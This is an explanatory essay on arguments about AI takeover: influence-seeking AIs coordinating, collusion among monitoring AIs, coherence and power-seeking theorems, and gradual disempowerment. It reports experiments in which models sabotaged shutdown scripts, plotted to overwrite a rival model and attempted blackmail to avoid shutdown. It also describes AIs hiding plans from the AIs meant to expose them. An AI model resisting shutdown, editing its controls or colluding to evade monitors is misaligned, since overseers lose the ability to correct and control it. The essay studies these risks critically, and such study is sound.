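Christiano's argument starts with training, which tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting AIs may want influence for its own sake. These would also score well, because an AI that does what developers want is more likely to be used and trusted. Christiano did not know how common such AIs would be. He thought it very plausible that they would appear by default, and possible but less likely that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid them.

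These AIs would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem honest and helpful, seeming honest and helpful becomes the best strategy for an AI that seeks influence. People could use other AIs as an "immune system" to find the ones seeking influence, but the detectors would have to outthink the AIs they were looking for, and might seek influence themselves.

For a while there are only scattered failures. An automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or an automated police system resists being switched off. People understand the danger in general terms but can't tell how large it is, and fixing it is expensive. If they deal with every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to do more.

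Eventually so much depends on AI that people could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then there is a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other shock. A few AIs stop behaving as intended, which makes the disturbance worse, and more AIs follow. Until then, each had a reason to behave well, because human institutions rewarded good behavior and would punish bad behavior. Once those institutions are failing, all the AIs lose that reason at about the same time. They don't need to have planned anything together, any more than customers in a bank run do.

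Unlike an ordinary disaster, the one Christiano describes does not end with people rebuilding, because the world still contains many capable, influence-seeking AIs that people can no longer get rid of. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out. One reader warned that the essay's language could hide how much force is involved. By this stage any effective army would consist of robots, so "influence" includes command of the weapons.

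Kokotajlo came to regard something like this as the most plausible route to disaster. In the discussion of his retraction, he described it as a coup in which powerful AIs decide the time has come to join together and overturn the old order. His version involves more deliberate coordination than Christiano's. An AI that rebels alone gets switched off, so each has reason to wait until enough others will join. The AIs must therefore be able to communicate in secret or predict one another well.

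Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on a single AI either. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a passage from their book saying that they could have told a story with "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences around the world", all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed militarily. In the book's online supplement, they call it "a hard call" whether one dominant AI will emerge. But the version with many AIs needs two demanding assumptions, that thousands of AIs would keep their plans secret and that those loyal to people would be too few or too weak to stop the rest.

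### Can AIs keep one another in check?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can design AI systems to prevent such plots. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing large tasks among many specialised AIs, much as a company divides them among departments. Some AIs compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, other AIs carry it out in small steps, and a separate group monitors the work. No single AI has to be trustworthy, because rival AIs have the job of exposing it.

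This works only if the AIs don't collude. Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a small number of similar AIs that can talk freely and watch one another's behaviour over many rounds, and when a plot can succeed even if some refuse to join. He would therefore use many AIs with different training and opposing tasks, limit what they can say to one another and keep them from knowing much about their situation. If a plot needs everyone's silence and each AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of it staying secret is 59 per cent with five AIs and about 0.5 per cent with fifty.

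Yudkowsky has objected that twenty AIs much smarter than people would notice that they all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do so whatever their designers intended. They wouldn't need to share goals, only to prefer a world they could divide among themselves to one in which people might switch them off. He thinks they could cooperate without talking if each could predict what the others would do. Such predictions are easier between similar AIs, so the strength of his objection depends largely on how different Drexler's AIs are from one another.

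Drexler's argument is strongest against the claim that powerful AIs will inevitably collude, because a single arrangement in which they would not is enough to refute it. The argument is much weaker as a forecast. Companies in a race may find it cheaper to run many copies of their best model and let those copies check one another, even though they would be as similar as AIs can be. Drexler himself says that good designs are not enough, since careless or malicious people can always build something worse. He proposes using trustworthy arrangements of AI to help prepare strong defences beforehand.

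AIs that do not collude may pose a different danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that rival AIs could fight a long war in which humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty". They still tentatively prefer a world of many AIs, because people might survive as members of a coalition, much as small states do.

### Five AIs and a shared flaw

Whether additional AIs make the world safer depends on how many of them must be misaligned for a catastrophe to happen, and on whether they tend to be misaligned together. Suppose five equally powerful AIs each have a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is misaligned is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5), and the probability that all five are is 0.03 per cent (0.2^5). If they share every flaw, either all are misaligned or none is, so both probabilities are 20 per cent.

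| Misaligned AIs needed for a catastrophe | Independent flaws | Half the risk shared | All flaws shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| At least three | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| All five | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |

In the middle column, there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that affects all five AIs. If there is no such flaw, each AI still has an independent 11 per cent risk, which brings its total risk to 20 per cent.

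If each such AI has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, a world with only one has a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. With five AIs whose flaws are independent, the risk rises to 67 per cent if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, but falls to 6 per cent if the aligned AIs can restrain the others as long as they are in the majority. The gap widens with more AIs. With twenty, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 99 per cent, while the chance that most are is below 0.1 per cent.

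One bad AI could cause some catastrophes more easily than others. It might release a pathogen or start a war before anyone could stop it, and loyal AIs could then do little except limit the damage. Taking and keeping control of the world is much harder while several equally capable AIs are working for people. Many AIs may therefore make mass death more likely and permanent disempowerment less likely.

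Shared flaws remove most of the protection. If half the risk is shared, the chance that all five AIs are misaligned rises from 0.03 per cent to 10 per cent, and adding more AIs could not bring it below that. Developers who use similar methods will tend to make similar mistakes. One developer might also run a million or more copies of a model, but these count as a single AI in this calculation because they all have the same flaws.

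The same problem affects an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use to support their preference for many AIs. They reason that if each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, a single dominant AI will probably be misaligned, but about 10 per cent of a large population will be aligned and can speak up for humanity. The claim about the large population holds only if the chances are largely independent. If one method of alignment works for every AI or for none, a large population has a 90 per cent chance of containing no aligned AIs, and people are no better off than with one.

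### Polarity and speed are separate questions

Fast takeoff and a single winner often appear together, but neither requires the other. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin sorted seven published scenarios by three features: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI takes over or many do, and what kind of misalignment is to blame. By a sudden jump they mean progress much faster than past trends would suggest. The first two features give this table:

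| | Sudden jump in ability | No sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| One AI takes over | The classical "brain in a box" | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff |
| Many AIs take over | "Flash economy" | Both parts of Christiano's essay, his later "Another (outer) alignment failure story", and "Production Web" |

"Flash economy", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, shows that even very rapid progress can leave several AIs in charge. A breakthrough makes several AIs superintelligent within months, slowly enough for the new abilities to spread between them. To avoid fighting, they divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors. Each runs an industry and tries to maximize its output. People enjoy free housing and luxury goods for the first year, but the AIs later use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. In this story, the AIs' ability to make peace with one another dooms humanity.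 "Production Web", also by Critch, is a slower version that gives people more time to regulate the industries or improve alignment.

Of the seven scenarios, only Kokotajlo's has a single AI win without a sudden jump, and his retraction makes that scenario less likely but does not rule it out. The scenarios with many AIs and no sudden jump do not depend on anyone keeping a lead. But Clarke and Martin note that AIs that have similar goals or cooperate well could take control with less individual ability, because they could pool what they have. In these scenarios, similarity and cooperation partly replace the superiority of one AI that the classical argument relies on.

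## Does the argument need AI that maximizes expected utility?

Every takeover scenario, whether it involves one AI or thousands, assumes that some AIs want power. The classical argument supports this assumption by treating a very capable AI as an expected-utility maximizer, which always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value. If more resources always raise that value, the AI always has a reason to acquire more. Developers don't build chatbots or agents as expected-utility maximizers, so the argument needs a reason to expect that capable AIs will become maximizers anyway.

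The usual reason to expect an AI to maximize expected utility is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital.

Suppose an agent prefers a ticket to Rome over one to Oslo, Oslo over Lima, and Lima over Rome. It will pay $5 to swap any ticket for one it prefers. It starts with the ticket to Lima. A dealer offers it Oslo for Lima plus $5, then Rome for Oslo plus $5, then Lima for Rome plus $5. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with its original ticket and $15 less. After twenty rounds it has lost $300. Philosophers call this a money pump. According to the argument, a capable AI or its developers would notice the loss and revise the AI's preferences until it behaved like an expected-utility maximizer.

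### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematics behind the last step dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem uses four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
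- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

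expected utility = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

The numbers come from the agent's choices between gambles. Suppose it likes A best and C least, and let *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. If it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, then *u*(B) = 0.7.

The theorem puts no limit on what the agent wants. An AI that assigns utility 1 to being switched off by noon and 0 to every other outcome meets the conditions as well as one that wants to own the galaxy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also did not prove that capable agents will meet the conditions.

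### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) generalizes the point about content. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when the agent does what it would do after a given history of the world, and 0 when it does anything else. The agent maximizes this function perfectly. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Nobody can exploit it, because it has no preferences to exploit, and it has no use for power.

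We therefore can't predict anything from the claim that an AI maximizes expected utility unless we also know what its utility function is about. Shah accepts that an AI with an explicitly written utility function would probably pursue goals in the ordinary sense, since a function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple. He argues only against the claim that intelligence implies goals, not against the separate claim that people are likely to build AI with goals.

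### Gaps in an agent's preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose options that are worse by its own standards. Thornley examined these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found that none of them establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such choices. The Dutch book arguments are, but they apply to an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

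Completeness matters most here. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. For many people it wouldn't, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so it cannot be an expected-utility maximizer.

A dealer could try to pump this agent too. He offers it the egg plus a dollar, and it takes the album instead. He then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album, and it accepts. The agent now has an egg when it could have had an egg and a dollar. But its preferences didn't require the second trade. Thornley points out that the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict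 preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can think ahead.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed money pumps for all four conditions, but those for conditions other than completeness assume that the agent has complete preferences. If the pump for completeness fails, it can't support the assumption that the other three need.

Preferential gaps could also matter for safety. An AI with a preferential gap between being switched off today and running for another year would have no reason to give anything up to keep itself running. An expected-utility maximizer has to prefer one of the two or be exactly indifferent, and even a slight advantage to running would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

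### Is exploitation worth avoiding?

Adam Bales, another philosopher, questions whether advanced AI would make itself unexploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If three directors rank three projects in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board then has the same circular preferences as the ticket buyer, even though each director's preferences are consistent. Companies still use votes after centuries of competition.

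Bales thinks the benefit of closing such loopholes is small. A loophole harms an AI only if somebody knows about it, has the right trades to offer and wants to exploit it. That person could also lie to the AI or threaten it, and consistent preferences wouldn't prevent either. Closing the loopholes may take a lot of effort. Calculating expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world takes an impossible amount of computing, and developers could put the same effort into making the AI better at its work. He concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI towards approximate maximization, especially in situations that come up often, but that we shouldn't expect exact maximization.

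### Pressure without proof

Shah's twitching robot shows only what is logically possible. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the argument should be judged by what is likely. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but the agent's own preferences may still conflict. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they agree.

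Grace's AI example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for about what $5 bought before. If the assistant cares about money, it has a reason to become more consistent, and its developers have a reason to make it so. An assistant that wastes less will also pursue its goals more effectively. Grace therefore expects greater consistency to make most AIs more goal-directed, and thinks they are unlikely to resolve their conflicts by deciding to twitch.

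But she doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. She later pointed out that attempts to repair inconsistent preferences can fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences still form a circle.

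Customers may not want a maximizer. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", which reliably achieve an outcome in familiar conditions without looking for new ways to achieve it. For example, a household robot could keep a house tidy using a huge number of reflexes, without considering new plans such as buying the company that makes its batteries.

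The strongest pressure probably comes from training. Developers reward AI agents for results, and an agent that keeps undoing its own work gets fewer results. Unlike the theorems, this explains why an AI would come to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people build AI and which tasks they choose. In his interview with AI Impacts, Shah expected training to produce a mishmash of heuristics that point in a particular direction but can't be neatly separated into a goal and an intelligence that serves it.

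### Planning is enough for a weaker argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a case that doesn't require AI to maximize expected utility. It concerns AIs with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. That model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

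The AI in this argument can be inconsistent, have gaps in its preferences and give up on a task that takes too many resources. It only has to recognize that some plans work better with more money, more computing power or less supervision. Carlsmith argues that people will have strong incentives to build such AIs, and that it will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. In his argument, some of the misaligned ones will then seek power over people on a growing scale, until humanity permanently loses control.

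The weaker premise, that an AI makes plans, is easier to believe than the premise that it maximizes expected utility, but it supports fewer predictions about what the AI will do. A maximizer takes every opportunity that raises its expected score, while a planner takes the opportunities it considers in the situations it meets, within the limits set by its training. A planner that would seek power in some situation might never encounter that situation in practice.

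### Counting goals

In 2022 the AI researchers Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a result that makes power-seeking look less dependent on perfect rationality. It applies to retargetable decision-makers, roughly those that can be made to bring about different outcomes by changing a setting, such as their goal or the rewards in their training. Under most settings, such a decision-maker favours an option that keeps more outcomes open over one that keeps fewer.

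Suppose an AI can accept being switched off, or stay on and then bring about outcome *a*, *b* or *c*. It could rank these four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Being switched off comes first in six of these rankings, and *a*, *b* or *c* comes first in the other 18. An AI that always picks its favourite outcome will therefore stay on in 75 per cent of the possible rankings.

The next table shows what happens to AIs that choose less well.

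| How the AI chooses | Rankings that favour staying on | Rankings that favour switching off | Average chance of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks its favourite | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| Picks its first choice 60% of the time, its second 25%, its third 15% | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| Picks at random from its top two | 12 | 0 (the other 12 are ties) | 75% |
| Always accepts being switched off | 0 | 24 | 0% |

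The careless AI in the second row and the easily satisfied one in the third stay on as often, on average, as the perfect maximizer. They tend to stay on because staying on can lead to three outcomes and shutting down to only one. Only the last AI lacks this tendency, because it isn't retargetable, meaning that changing its goal doesn't change how it responds to the off switch.

75 per cent of rankings need not mean a 75 per cent chance, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. If they train it to rank being switched off first whenever somebody asks, most of the AIs they produce may have one of the six rankings that favour it. The result also depends on how we divide the outcomes. If the AI could choose between three ways of leaving things behind before it was switched off, there would be three outcomes on each side and the tendency would disappear.

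### From keeping options open to taking over

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what follows if we draw an AI's goals at random. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than any other to satisfy the AI, and that how much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes another. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, the AI is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first is to seize resources and the second is to leave them alone.

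Gallow does find some biases when the AI has more than two options or makes a series of choices. It tends to favour acts with more predictable results. Suppose it must choose among three acts, one with a known result and two whose results each depend on a coin toss. If how much it likes each possible world is drawn independently from the same bell curve, it picks the predictable act about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent. An even split would be 33 per cent each. The AI also tends to preserve its present desires and to favour choices that give it more options later.

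That last bias is the one in the counting example. Gallow doesn't think it amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense, let alone to catastrophe. If an AI made itself smarter, its future might even become less predictable, since it wouldn't know what its smarter successor would decide. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one of the other biases, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

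Gallow also distinguishes the claim that an AI would find power useful if it had it from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to seek power, which people often confuse. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI sent to buy a quart of milk would gain nothing by stockpiling resources first, because that would delay the milk.

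Gallow acknowledges that his random goals are a strange model of real AI. A goal drawn from all possible goals might concern the exact position of every atom, while people train AIs to do familiar things like write software and make money. Resources are useful for many of these familiar goals. So Gallow's result weakens the argument that intelligence alone leads to power-seeking, but it doesn't settle whether the goals companies are likely to give AI would lead to it.

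Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading mathematical results of this kind face five challenges. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that the case for catastrophe needs AIs that want power badly enough to disempower humanity in getting it, and that a mild tendency to keep options open is not enough. For example, an AI that resists being switched off so it can finish a spreadsheet has kept an option open, but this doesn't show that it would disempower humanity. Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes that AIs would want power this badly.

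Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more sympathetic, concluding that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because we can't always rank its options by how much power they give it. Control of a bank may be more useful for one goal and control of a laboratory for another. He thinks the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. The prediction that AI will seek power therefore also depends partly on the assumption of superhuman capability.

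### What language models have done

Experiments can test whether existing AIs have these tendencies. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the research group Palisade, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. After the third problem, the model was told that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut down its computer. The model could edit that script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

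This resembles the counting example, but the model had been told to finish the problems and may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to following that instruction. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment that year and told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested more models and wordings, and found that several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered even when told not to. In some versions the rate of interference reached 97 per cent. The results vary so much with the wording that they are poor evidence for a fixed drive to survive, but they do show that an AI can disable an off switch to finish a trivial task.

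In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, measured how well models from three companies could do the separate parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan. They used the results to estimate how well each model would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities. Most models did worse than this estimate, and encouraging them made only a moderate difference. They behaved as if they had goals, but didn't use their full abilities to pursue them. These models were from 2025, and developers have since trained agents much harder on long tasks, which could well have narrowed the gap.

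The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list other cases in a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. In one test, a model plotted to overwrite a competing model with a copy of itself. In another, a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Researchers designed these situations to tempt the models, so the cases show what the models can do under pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often the models would do it in ordinary use. Training can also reduce such behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues found with older Claude models.

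### How much power would an AI want?

Cappelen and his co-authors concede that AIs might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States seek power too, and most don't try to wipe out their neighbours. But they add that even a moderate desire for self-preservation becomes more dangerous if people constantly replace AIs, take what they produce and frustrate their goals.

Whether an AI that maximizes expected utility tries to take over depends on its chance of success and on how much it values winning compared with what it already has. Suppose it values complete control at 100 and being shut down at 0, and has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it tries. The attempt is then worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 to it. It will leave things as they are if it values its present position at 80, but it will try if people have made that position worth only 20. An AI that values every unit of resources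 equally, owns one unit and could win a million will try at any chance better than one in a million, provided that it would lose only that one unit if it failed.

How much people have left afterwards depends on the same thing. Suppose an AI has won, and it gives human welfare 1 per cent of the weight in its decisions and a project of its own 99 per cent. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the AI gives people nothing, because it values every unit more when it goes to the project. If each doubling is worth the same, the AI chooses the human share *s* that maximizes 0.99 log(1 − *s*) + 0.01 log(*s*), which is *s* = 0.01, so people keep 1 per cent of everything. In an economy that had spread into space, this could be far more than they have today, but they would keep it only as long as the AI's preferences stayed the same.

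An expected-utility maximizer would therefore take everything and leave people nothing only if its goals always had a use for more resources and gave people no weight. Nobody has shown that rationality implies such goals, and it is unclear how often training would produce them. The case for expecting some power-seeking is stronger, because companies want AIs that plan, and many plans are easier to carry out with more resources and less interference. Some power-seeking is enough to make a misaligned AI dangerous if it can take over with little effort or risk, or if many such AIs each take a little power. But the probability of a takeover then depends on what the AI stands to gain, what it risks and how people treat it, and we can't infer these from its intelligence.

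## Could humanity lose control without any AI seizing it?

Some accounts of AI risk involve no takeover and don't require any AI to seek power. People gradually hand over tasks and decisions because AI does the work better or more cheaply, until they can no longer change society's direction. These accounts don't depend on a fast takeoff, a single dominant AI or an expected-utility maximizer, but they do require AI that can do most work at least as well as human experts.

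### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known argument that this could happen is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. Ideas survive only if people take an interest in them and pass them on. Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and the cooperation of most citizens, so a ruler who starves the population soon has no army.

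AI could remove this need in each system. If it does nearly all the work, people earn little in wages. If it also decides what companies buy and build, people have less say over what the economy produces. It could make most of the stories, news and arguments that people see. In government, it could draft laws, collect taxes and police the streets. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the end point as a state that AI runs effectively but that gives citizens no way to take part.

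The cultural step is the least obvious. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson criticizes much of the paper but thinks it makes a great point here. In the past, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or staying alive became poor and lost out to other groups. Once AI does the work, such a group can stay rich and its beliefs can spread.

Each AI in this scenario may do exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

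### From wages to political leverage

Losses in one system can cause losses in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's income is 100 a year, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital, such as shares, land and machines. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. AI then pushes wages down to 20.

| | Wages | Capital income | Tax revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
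|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 24 | 75% |
| After AI, economy the same size | 20 | 80 | 18 | 33% |
| After AI, economy twice the size | 20 | 180 | 33 | 18% |

If the economy doesn't grow, the government loses a quarter of its revenue just as many people need its help. If the economy doubles, the government has more revenue than before but hardly depends on workers for it. Workers lose leverage in both cases, because the machines can keep running without them. Before AI, a general strike would have stopped the machines too, threatening nearly all the government's revenue. After AI, strikers in the larger economy can withhold only 6 of the 33 in revenue.

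The owners of capital now pay most of the tax and can press for lower rates, or for laws that let AI replace more people. Wages then fall again. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens. AI would also give that state more influence over what citizens believe, which could make it harder for them to organize.

How far this goes depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 percentage points of their influence, and every point lost causes *r* more points of loss elsewhere. If *r* is below 1, the total is:

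10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − *r*)

People lose 12.5 points if *r* is 0.2 and 50 points if it is 0.8. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured *r*, and it could change with conditions.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a path with much more disruption than Kulveit's story, in which nothing has to break down and people could be getting richer throughout. In the classical view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

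On the decisive path, one superintelligence causes the damage, reaches almost every important system and meets no effective resistance. On the accumulative path, many different AIs each damage some part of society. Damage to one part makes the others more fragile, and society becomes less able to correct itself. An event that a healthier society would have survived can then trigger a catastrophe.

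Kasirzadeh sets her example in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another too much to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

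She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than those civilizations were, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and the same connections helped the world develop and distribute vaccines. The step from a worldwide disaster to an unrecoverable one is therefore the least supported part of her argument.

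### Getting what you measure

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slower failure than the sudden breakdown in the second part. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for other goals. For example, an AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping those that work, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.

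Suppose a police force trains an AI to reduce reported burglaries. Spending a million pounds on patrols would prevent 100 burglaries, while spending it on making burglaries harder to report would remove 300 from the statistics. The AI recommends the second option, and the figures improve while people become less safe. Christiano expects similar failures throughout society. In his scenario, companies profit by manipulating their customers, and investors grow richer, but their advisers only make them think their money is having an effect.

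For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to repair without AI, which is pursuing something easy to measure. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a time, and thoughtful observers can disagree about whether the changes are bad.

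Christiano thinks fast progress would make all this worse, but he would be scared even if people had several years. His story doesn't assume that AI seeks power, but it still relies on misalignment, since the AIs pursue measurements instead of what people care about. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who would not want anyone to undo the change.

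### Flint's argument from human power

Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) assumes even less, making no claim about whether AIs have goals, how fast they improve or how many there are. Flint begins by observing that every powerful system today, from the courts to Google's search engine, needs people to keep it running, but AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems that run without them.

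People are good at improving things they can take apart and adjust, such as aeroplanes and telephones. They can't yet do this with human minds, so every powerful system has contained parts they couldn't redesign. Without those parts, people could improve the whole system, and Flint expects human power would then grow quickly over years or decades. Existential risk has historically risen with human power, so he thinks another rapid increase should worry us unless people take special care. He sees little sign of such care in a world where ordinary economic incentives set the pace of AI.

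Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gains great wealth and the ability to remake the world. The teenager might do harm without losing control. Flint allows that people might keep their new power until the end of the universe, so his argument doesn't imply disempowerment. It also gives little indication of how large the risk is, because much of the historical increase came from nuclear weapons, and a few examples of this kind are a weak basis for forecasting the effects of another technology.

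### What has to be true instead

Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and Christiano replace the classical assumptions with others that are also demanding. In Kulveit's and Christiano's accounts, AI has to replace people very widely, including as managers, officials and soldiers. Otherwise, people could bargain by refusing to work in any vital system that still needed them. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires less replacement, but AI has to damage many systems at once. People must also fail to respond effectively for years, and the effects that reinforce the losses must be stronger than those that oppose them.

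Proponents of the classical argument have to explain how an AI could defeat people who resist it. In the gradual versions people have much more time, so proponents have to explain why people either don't resist or don't succeed. Davidson thinks the extra time makes a large difference. People would see the problem develop, could use AI to help understand it, and would have a very strong incentive to act if everyone was losing influence. Races between developers are one reason people might still fail.

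Jedlička argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out most of the reasons to expect people to resist. Both describe feedback that worsens the losses but none that limits them. The societies they describe move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although in reality people who feel threatened form movements, pass laws and fight over who gets what. This resistance could make *r* negative in the formula above. If every point lost led people to win back half a point, the total loss would be 6.7 points instead of 10.

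This is a good reason to doubt that humanity would lose control smoothly, but the resistance wouldn't necessarily protect people. Jedlička expects a "social singularity", in which the prospect of powerful AI causes major social disruption before the AI arrives. A violent struggle over AI might lead to better institutions, but it might also be the trigger that Kasirzadeh describes.

### Is AI replacing people yet?

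*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, reviews evidence on both sides of the debate over how far AI will replace workers. Some studies suggest that AI takes over repetitive tasks and leaves people more time for creative, strategic or social work. Others find that language models can also do some non-routine mental work, which makes it less certain that new jobs will make up for lost ones.

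An AI that can do many tasks may still be unable to do a whole job, and in late 2026 the leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The last few tasks matter a great deal for Kulveit's argument. If AI does 90 per cent of the work in a power station and people do the rest, the station still stops when those people strike. They may even be able to demand higher pay, because each of them now keeps more machinery running. They lose this leverage only when AI can do the last 10 per cent too, or when there are so many replacements that nobody has to negotiate with them.

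However, people could lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If these teams win most of the work, and their output reflects human values less well than people's own work would, culture and the economy could drift away from those values while employment stays high. Employment figures alone would then not show an important part of the change.

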